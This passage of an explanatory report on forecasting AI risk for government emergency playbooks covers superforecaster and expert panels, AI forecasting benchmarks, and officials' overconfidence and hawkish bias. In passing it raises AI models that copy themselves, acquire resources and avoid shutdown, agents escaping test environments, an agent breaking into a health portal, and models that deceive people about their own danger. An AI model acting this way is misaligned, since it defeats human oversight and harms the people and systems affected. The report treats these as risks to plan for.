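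Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of person. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, because people's errors partly cancel, but it still did not clearly beat the trend line. A planner should therefore work out what the trend implies before paying for a panel, and ask the panel to justify any departure from it. The no-change rule never predicts an emergency, so it is no use for planning for one, however good its average score.

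The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, which is the most important result for a playbook. If a planner tested 40 people on two-year questions and kept the best ten, then on this evidence the ten would disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe about as much as the other 30, and their typical estimate would be about the same.

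So a short-run test can help choose someone to forecast whether a hospital's systems will be back by Thursday. It gives no reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%, or to dismiss worried specialists as bad forecasters or sceptics as people who don't understand AI. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to rare events, or 38 questions may be too few to show that it does. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, which is too late for a plan that a government needs now. Until then, a planner who wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe should recruit from both camps.

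### What sceptics and worried specialists disagree about

After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, a team led by Josh Rosenberg recruited 11 people worried about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median worried participant spent 31.

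In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse of comparable gravity) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small shifts may have had little to do with the arguments, since many participants gave other reasons for them. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the other side does not explain the gap.

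The participants then looked for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

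The sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance, but if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%. Weighted by that 1% chance, the rise is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the question is nearly worthless to a forecaster hoping to settle the argument by 2030. It is still one of the best available for a playbook, because people whose estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 200 agree that this event would be bad news. It could serve as a trigger before anyone agrees on the overall risk.

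The groups also agreed more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. That question also counted large falls in population or well-being short of extinction, so some of the agreement comes from its broader wording. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

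The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A commenter on the report objected that this need not be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory when the historical record supports the other side.

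The lack of movement is striking, though it is not unusual for people to hold on to their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and the other 41% or so were classed as "complicated". Those scholars often had new experiments to discuss. Because people arguing about 2100 have no such experiments, a planner should not expect a long meeting to produce consensus on catastrophe.

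### The expert panel in 2026

The institute's largest project on AI is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and asks the same people for forecasts every month. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The first surveys found little difference between experts and superforecasters, though experts expected somewhat more progress where they differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by 2040. The most pessimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 30% or less. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to one of these,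 the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and that its AI agents had found it. This happened about one year into the 15-year forecast period, though a single outcome doesn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so a couple of problems could change the score a lot, but the error was still in the same direction as the tournament's.

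By the spring of 2026 the panel had begun to catch up with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose forecasts had been furthest behind events in 2022, raised their rating by about twice as much.

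On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups expected the task length to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

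Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, both groups expected it much later, with a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey defined it strictly, as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times their cost. A planner comparing these dates with a company leader's prediction has to check that both refer to the same kind of system.

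The next survey, from May and June 2026, is more relevant to a playbook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a one in three chance of one by then. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors introduced by AI in critical infrastructure. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

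Superforecasters and specialists who disagree about extinction largely agree about the kind of emergency a government is most likely to face, so a minister can justify preparing for a failed power grid without choosing between them.

The panel's record also shows how much depends on the wording of a question. The median forecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. Earlier, the institute had asked experts what share of panellists would pick a rapid-progress scenario as the best match in 2030. It reported their answer, 23%, as the chance they gave that scenario of happening by 2030, and changed the text after readers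 pointed out the difference.

### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, scores AI systems and people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a rough probability.

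In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's ranked slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions. The post's caveats include that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time.

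In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected strongly that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with a snapshot of individuals working largely alone, when superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also noted that an earlier model's answers had correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but both points can be checked.

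*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasts on ForecastBench with the market price that forecasters are shown, which dates from ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 entries with enough results, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Cassi scored about 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, the only two entries to come close to showing a real advantage. The superforecasters had also seen the price, so the finding limits what the benchmark can show about people as much as about machines.

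A comparison with fresh human forecasts is consistent with the July announcement. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly matches ten of its professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they won by 0.26 in summer 2026, a margin far too small to mean anything. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. By then, de Neufville was working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

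Speed and price may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one commercial system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes for $8. A second system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. A duty officer can't commission a team of superforecasters at three in the morning, but can get an AI estimate in time to brief a minister.

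### Using AI forecasts in an AI emergency

Most of the questions that AI systems have answered well are unconditional, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. A government deciding whether to suspend a service needs a conditional forecast of how likely serious harm would be if the service kept running, and it can never observe the outcomes of both choices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among the things researchers still need to test, even though AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions.

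AI systems may also make the same mistakes as one another, because many forecasting products use the same few underlying models and search the same web pages. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *ρ*. The error of the average of *n* forecasts then has variance σ²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). Averaging ten independent forecasts cuts the variance by 90%. If the correlation is 0.8, an invented but plausible figure for ten systems built on one model, the cut is only 18%. Ten AI systems that all forecast 4% may therefore be little better than one, though their agreement will look very convincing in a briefing.

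In an AI emergency, AI forecasting systems could all make the same mistake about the AI involved. If AI developers' models underestimate what a new kind of agent can do, every forecasting system built on those models will probably underestimate it too. Human specialists also share blind spots, as the 2022 forecasts of AI progress show, but theirs are at least partly different.

An AI forecaster may also depend on the system under investigation. If the government's forecasting tool runs on the service that the minister may suspend, suspending it would also disable the tool, and the developer might learn from the government's queries what it is considering. If officials fear that the model deceives people, its estimate of its own danger deserves very little trust. A government can deal with much of this by buying forecasts from at least two unrelated developers and keeping a tool on its own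 computers.

AI forecasts seem most useful for the questions that planners can check within days, such as whether an outside company will confirm a copied file or when a service will recover. People should record their own estimates before they see the machine's, because otherwise they will tend to drift towards it and the planner will lose the independent opinion that made them worth asking. (Whether a language model should sit on a Delphi panel in place of a person is a separate matter.)

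### Who volunteers and who has a stake

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was relatively worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, though they were only a fraction of the participants.

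The adversarial collaboration deliberately selected people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists suggested them. This made sense for studying a disagreement, but the 25% figure describes 11 people chosen for being worried, so it doesn't show how common their view is. People who think AI extinction is a silly idea will also rarely give up weeks to discuss it. However, worry was also common in Grace and colleagues' much larger survey of AI researchers.

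A planner can reduce the problem by choosing whom to invite before asking anyone's opinion, paying participants for their time, and publishing how many people refused or dropped out. If half the specialists drop out, as they did in 2022, the remaining answers need a warning.

Company staff are a harder case, because excluding them would lose the best information. Only OpenAI could see that the Medicare breach was one of many incidents. But staff, like their employers, have an interest in avoiding a suspension, and many own shares. Company leaders also have reasons to advertise how powerful the technology will be. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. LEAP's median expert, asked a stricter question, said 2050.

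Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public in August 2026 and published the results that October as *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff who replied, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The gap has at least three possible explanations: staff may have seen stronger models than the public has, people who expect dramatic progress may be more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, or staff may have persuaded themselves of a belief that suits their employer. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the forecast could be right even if either of the last two is true. Since 2022, people who expected slow progress have mostly been wrong.

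LEAP found no clear difference between the forecasts of industry experts and those of economists, academic computer scientists or policy researchers. That is mildly reassuring, but only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at the five leading AI companies, and the comparison covered AI progress more than danger. A company's incentives could easily differ between the two subjects, because claims that a product is powerful attract customers, while claims that it is out of control put them off.

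Planners should therefore rely on company staff mainly for facts that others can check. An engineer can report what the logs show, which systems the agent reached and whether the patch worked, while an outside engineer checks the same logs. When the playbook needs an estimate of the chance of serious harm, the developer's estimate should be labeled as the developer's and listed beside estimates from people with no stake in the answer. Officials have no financial stake, but their estimates have calibration problems of their own.

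The people who judge forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's reputation depends partly on its benchmark. Alexander admits to a similar temptation. Two AI systems put the chance of a verified US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's allies had invested heavily in that project, and Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. Alexander may be right, but a minister could say the same about any forecast that counted against a favourite policy. The playbook should therefore specify, before anyone sees the forecasts, which questions each source may answer.

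## National-security officials: calibration and hawkish bias

Few security officials own shares in an AI company, but many will have to use an AI playbook, and some will write one. Researchers have good evidence on how well officials judge probabilities, but patchier evidence on whether they lean towards confrontation.

### Overconfidence in a test of 1,894 officials

Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested students at four military colleges, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Armed forces in Europe and North America normally require colonels to take a graduate degree at such a college, so Friedman could reach people who seldom answer surveys. About 73% were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, more than 90% of students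 took part, so the results depend much less on who volunteered than surveys of AI specialists do.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

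When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. When they claimed certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared the officials with online workers who took one of the same surveys, and with Good Judgment Project volunteers, who had answered different questions.

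| Probability stated | True for officials | True for online workers | True for Good Judgment Project volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials did about as well as the online workers, although assessing foreign affairs is part of their job. Statements they were 95% certain of were true only seven percentage points more often than statements they were 80% certain of. A playbook that requires an official to be 95% sure instead of 80% sure would therefore add delay but very little assurance.

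The Brier score, where lower is better, measures the effect of this overconfidence. A 90% claim scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such claims are true 57% of the time, the average is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 57% would have scored about 0.245. The statements the officials rated likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their exaggerated confidence cancelled the benefit of that knowledge.

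The officials' average score over all questions was 0.280, and 68% scored worse than 0.25. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

In an AI playbook, overconfidence could do more harm when officials underestimate a danger than when they raise a false alarm. In the invented case of the escaped agent, the minister should suspend the service if the chance of serious harm is above 5%. Some of the officials Friedman surveyed answered in the standard terms of US intelligence instead of numbers, and statements they called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. If an AI emergency were like the survey, a minister who heard that the danger was remote would still have reason to suspend the service.

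Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat the chance as closer to 40% than 10%. That makes sense for the survey, where many of the statements are true, but it would be bad advice for someone sorting alerts about AI systems, most of which are false alarms. If 10 alerts in 100 turn out to be real, an overconfident estimate of 2% should move towards 10%, not 40%.

### Asking the question both ways

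The officials were also more inclined to believe a statement than to doubt it. To check that the survey's wording did not cause this, Friedman asked half of a group, for example, for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244.

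Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false. Alternatively, people may tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Either way, the remedy is to ask about several explanations at once, which US analysts largely failed to do with Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002. A duty officer who is asked "How likely is it that a foreign government did this?" should also be given a list of the other possible culprits.

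### What two minutes of training did

Friedman gave 689 officials a text to read before the survey, which took about two minutes to read, and gave 643 others no text. It said that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed their results on a graph, and explained that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. The officials who read it had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

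That is a good result for two minutes, but 0.274 is still a worse score than officials would get by answering 50% to everything. The text closed about 40% of the gap. About 91% of the improvement came from officials becoming more cautious, not from getting better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until an emergency a year later. The text is short enough to print at the top of a playbook's estimate form.

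The study measures quick impressions. An officer filling in a college survey has less reason to think hard than one advising a minister. The officials worked alone, and nobody reviewed their answers. Forecasts were only a small part of the data, though the officials were even more overconfident in them. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis, and that crises often leave no time for anything more.

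### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Finished intelligence reports can look very different. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts, who worked on the Middle East according to Friedman, had given numerical probabilities for their forecasts. Subject experts then established what had happened.

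About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the overall frequency of the events every time would have scored 0.24. The analysts were underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified. They were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out forecasts too vague to score and others that used words like "could" without a number. When they put each group back in with middling values, the average score rose to 0.090 and 0.097, still very good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) scored another 2,013 forecasts, this time expressed in words such as "likely", and again found good accuracy and underconfidence.

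So the meaning of a 90% estimate depends on who gives it. When the officials in Friedman's study rated a statement 90% likely, it was true 57% of the time. The correction that best fitted the Canadian forecasts raised 90% to about 99%. A planner who applied Friedman's correction to the Canadian reports would make good forecasts much worse.

The difference has several possible explanations, and the two studies can't separate them. The Canadians had time and were writing about a region they followed for a living. They could also choose what to forecast. One of their forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, a useful forecast but usually a safe one. Friedman's officials had to answer the questions they were given.

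Other records are mixed. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but later improved. Another study, of 99 forecasts by US analysts, found that the analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

An official's first estimate in an AI emergency will probably resemble those in Friedman's survey more than those in the Canadian reports, because there will be little time and few governments have analysts who have studied AI agents for as long as others have studied the Middle East. A written assessment a day later deserves more trust, but nobody has scored enough such assessments of AI to say how much more. Governments could start now by asking their analysts for probabilities on AI questions that resolve within months and keeping the answers.

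### Why a hawk's arguments may sound better than they are

Officials can also have a hawkish bias, a systematic lean towards suspicion, confrontation or force beyond what the evidence supports. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist, argued in 2007 that nearly all ordinary errors of judgment push people this way in a conflict. In a longer version, *Hawkish Biases* (2009), they describe seven of these biases and argue that a leader who hears advice from a hawk and a dove will find the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

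People overrate themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. Entrepreneurs typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, although about a third of small businesses succeed. Kahneman and Renshon think most wars begin when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. In an experimental war game, players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though the effect was statistically significant only for men.

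People also blame character for behavior that circumstances caused, a mistake psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In one experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers believed. They inferred that the writers agreed with their essays even when they knew the positions had been assigned. People make this error selectively with an enemy, attributing its hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to pressure.

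They also assume that their own good intentions are obvious, which Kahneman and Renshon call the illusion of transparency. In the Korean War, UN forces advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, later wrote that the Chinese must have known the advance was no threat to them, but China sent almost 800,000 troops into the war.

Loss aversion makes concessions harder. In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug asked an average of $7.12 to sell it, while classmates who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.50. In arms talks, a 10% cut in a country's own arsenal feels bigger than a 10% cut in its rival's, so a fair deal looks unfair to both sides.

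People who face a certain loss often gamble to avoid it. Most prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. Leaders who are losing a war may fight on for the same reason.

The pseudo-certainty effect is harder to spot. Suppose a game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing and otherwise offers a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Players must choose before it starts, and 74% of them pick the "sure" $30. That option is really a 25% chance of $30, and the other is a 20% chance of $45. When researchers described the options that way, 58% chose the chance of $45. Israeli hawks in the 1970s argued that the Sinai Peninsula would be a definite advantage in a war with Egypt. They gave too little weight to the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. Israel did return it, and decades of peace followed.

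Finally, people think less of an offer when it comes from an opponent. Kahneman and Renshon call this reactive devaluation and cite an experiment in which Israeli Jews judged a peace plan partly by who had supposedly written it.

### When suspicion is reasonable

Most of this evidence comes from people who were not in a conflict, as Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge. They also say nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, so they compare a leader with an imaginary objective observer. Historians disagree about what such an observer would have thought, so these comparisons are open to dispute.

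Hawks are sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of Europe in the 1930s, when more politicians should have blamed Hitler's character instead of the Treaty of Versailles. Some of the biases could also favour peace. Loss aversion makes people reluctant to give up what they have, and a war puts a lot of that at risk. Over-optimistic leaders may expect too much from negotiations.

Leaning towards suspicion can also be sensible when one mistake would do more harm than the other. Suppose that ignoring a hostile intrusion would do ten times as much harm as responding to a harmless one. By the rule for setting a threshold, a government should respond whenever the chance of hostility is above roughly 10%. An official who recommends responding at 15% is therefore not biased, even though the intrusion was probably harmless. The official would be biased if they put the chance at 60% when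 the evidence supports 15%. The harm from a needless response should also include the risk of starting a conflict, which a hawk may leave out.

A planner can therefore look for a hawkish bias in officials' probabilities, if the playbook has officials state these separately, but can't detect one from their recommendations.

Warning people about these biases helps less reliably than warning them about overconfidence. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon describes an experiment at Harvard Business School in which negotiators who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better. But in another experiment, making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error strengthened it. Thinking longer may not help either. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which players of a computer game became more suspicious of their partners after spending several minutes imagining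 the partners' motives.

### Groups and advisers

Governments rarely leave such decisions to one person. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments that tested whether groups cancel out their members' errors. The experiments compared individuals with groups, some with a leader and some whose members decided as equals.

One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. Another tested whether people are more likely to see a side effect as intentional when it is harmful. In the philosopher Joshua Knobe's original version, a company chairman approves a programme knowing that it will affect the environment, but cares only about profit. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but few say he helped it intentionally if the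 effect is good. The remaining experiment tested whether people value an offer less because it comes from an adversary.

Groups were as susceptible to all three biases as individuals were, and neither having a leader nor equal status among members reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. The participants were not officials, and a group that meets for one experiment lacks the expertise and rivalries of a real security council. Still, the results give planners little reason to think that a committee would remove these biases.

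In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than expected. Kertzer thought group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this kind of risk-taking.

If groups keep their members' leanings, it matters who the members are. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The count was 2,881 in a 2022 draft. The records include 1,134 speakers, from presidents to mid-level officials.

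Most of the advisers had died, so the researchers could not survey them. Instead, they used a Cold War survey of American foreign-policy elites, which had 15 questions about matters such as using force against communism, to work out how hawkishness varied with party, military service, education and similar facts. They then estimated each adviser's hawkishness from biographical details. The method is crude, since two people with the same background get much the same score whatever they believed.

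The estimates nevertheless predicted what people said. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. The meetings produced 950 substantive decisions about adversaries, of which the researchers classed 702 as conflictual, from making threats to using force, and 248 as cooperative. The predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 when the most dovish advisers did the talking to 0.42 when the most hawkish did. The president's estimated hawkishness made almost no difference, though eight presidents are too few to establish much.

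Presidents might have invited hawks when they had already decided to be tough. But the result held after accounting for the subject of each meeting and differences between administrations. It also held in a test that left out the meetings and compared how hawkish senior advisers were each month with US involvement in military disputes. Selective invitations are therefore less likely to explain the pattern, but advisers were never assigned at random.

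The study shows that choosing who attends a crisis meeting is part of making policy. An AI playbook that fills the meeting with security officials has already influenced the response, even if the rest of the playbook is neutral. The study does not show that the hawks were wrong, though. President Kennedy's blockade of Cuba in 1962 was a conflictual act, but it was milder than the air strikes some advisers wanted.

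Evidence is mixed on whether experienced leaders keep their advisers' biases in check. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares the two Iraq wars, in which many of the same officials advised first George H. W. Bush and then George W. Bush. Saunders argues that the father knew enough to monitor his advisers, while the son's inexperience made their biases worse. But Jost and colleagues found that hawkish advisers influenced experienced Cold War presidents as much as inexperienced ones. Saunders's two cases show how supervision might work, and this larger study suggests that planners shouldn't count on it.

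### Are military officers more hawkish than civilians?

The evidence on whether military officers are more hawkish than civilians is mixed, so limiting the number of generals may not balance a group of advisers. *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (Betts, 1977) found that American military advisers were generally no more eager than civilians to enter a conflict, but wanted to use more force once the country was in one. *Choosing Your Battles* (Feaver and Gelpi, 2004) found a similar pattern over a much longer period. The US started fewer military disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) compared many countries and found that those with strong civilian control of the armed forces were less likely to start disputes.

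These findings can be reconciled because they concern officers in different roles. An officer who advises an elected president knows that someone else will make the decision and that soldiers will suffer if it is a bad one. An officer who governs a country has different incentives and may have taken power by force. Betts's result is more relevant to a playbook in a democracy. It suggests asking whether to act before asking how much force to use, and treating officers' advice on the second question with more caution.

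Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, were generally more hawkish on the biographical measure than secretaries of state. But after Jost and colleagues controlled for estimated hawkishness, an extra military officer at a presidential meeting made no clear difference to the number of conflictual decisions. An extra Defense Department official was associated with roughly 14% more of these decisions, and an extra intelligence official with roughly 38% more. The balance between conflictual and cooperative decisions did tilt towards conflict when more officers attended.

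These percentages describe who was present, and the researchers did not design the study to measure each department's influence. Intelligence officials may simply attend when there is a threat to discuss. Still, the figures suggest that a planner who only counts military advisers will miss much of the variation. *The Role of Advisors* (2025), by the same researchers, traces the advice people give to their ideology and social surroundings as well as their organisation.

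On calibration there was no difference to explain. Friedman found that officers and civilians were equally overconfident.

However, officers may have more influence than their knowledge of AI justifies. In *Armies and Influence*, Jost and Kertzer found that the public defers more to people with military backgrounds, even on non-military issues. If that carries over to AI, voters may trust a retired general's opinion on whether a model can copy itself more than that of the engineer who read the logs.

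### What this could mean in an AI crisis

None of these studies put officials in an AI emergency, so what follows is inference. The clearest danger is that officials blame a foreign state for an accident. Suppose an agent from a Chinese company had broken into Australia's Medicare portal the same way OpenAI's agent did. Officials would have seen what looked like a hostile act and a suspect they already distrusted, and asking "Did Beijing do this?" would have inclined them to answer yes.

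OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia. If a Chinese company had taken that long, it would probably have looked like a cover-up, although either company could have been waiting to be sure of the facts. And if the Chinese government had known nothing about the agent, it might have said very little because it assumed its innocence was obvious.

Some extra suspicion of a rival would be justified, because states do hack each other and a rival has more reason to do it than an ally's company does. The error would be to add more suspicion than that difference justifies. A playbook can make this error less likely by requiring officials, before anyone drafts a response, to complete one set of probabilities that adds up to 100%, covering a state operation, criminals using the model, a company's test that went wrong and any other cause.

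Officials might also refuse a pause for fear of a rival. If two countries' leading AI developers both reported agents escaping from their test environments, and one government proposed that both countries stop training new models for three months, the other government's officials might trust the idea less because of who proposed it. They would feel the loss of their own lead more keenly than the gain from stopping the rival's work. As in the argument about the Sinai, they might also say that a lead would be a definite advantage if the race continued, and forget that a pause might change whether the race continues.

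National-security officials could be right to refuse a pause. If they can't check whether the rival has stopped too, pausing may only give the rival the lead. The useful questions are how likely the rival is to cheat, how soon anyone would notice, and how much damage three months of cheating would do. An official who can't answer them may be right to suspect the rival, but hasn't estimated the risk.

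The research suggests that the preference for gambling over a certain loss will also tempt a minister to wait when disaster looks likely. Suspending a service means accepting a definite loss of $2 billion, while waiting might mean losing nothing. At a 5% chance of disaster, the minister may instead be tempted to suspend the service, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance. So a published threshold would be most valuable when disaster already looks likely.

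### Fear of rivals and fear of AI

An official who waits too long to suspend a dangerous system is not cautious enough about AI, but may be extremely cautious about China. A person can be hawkish towards a rival without being worried about AI, and vice versa. Together, these two attitudes lead to four positions on the proposed pause.

| | Thinks the AI systems are dangerous | Thinks the AI systems are manageable |
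|---|---|---|
| **Distrusts the rival** | Suspend at home, and demand proof that the rival has stopped | Refuse the pause and try to stay ahead |
| **Thinks the rival may keep a deal** | Accept the pause and negotiate a longer one | Keep training, but share information to prevent misunderstandings |

Officials in different positions can support the same action for different reasons. When the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, one official could have supported it for fear of what foreigners would do with the models, and another because they feared the models themselves and wanted fewer people to use them. A planner who counts both as experts who think the models are dangerous will overstate how much the two agree.

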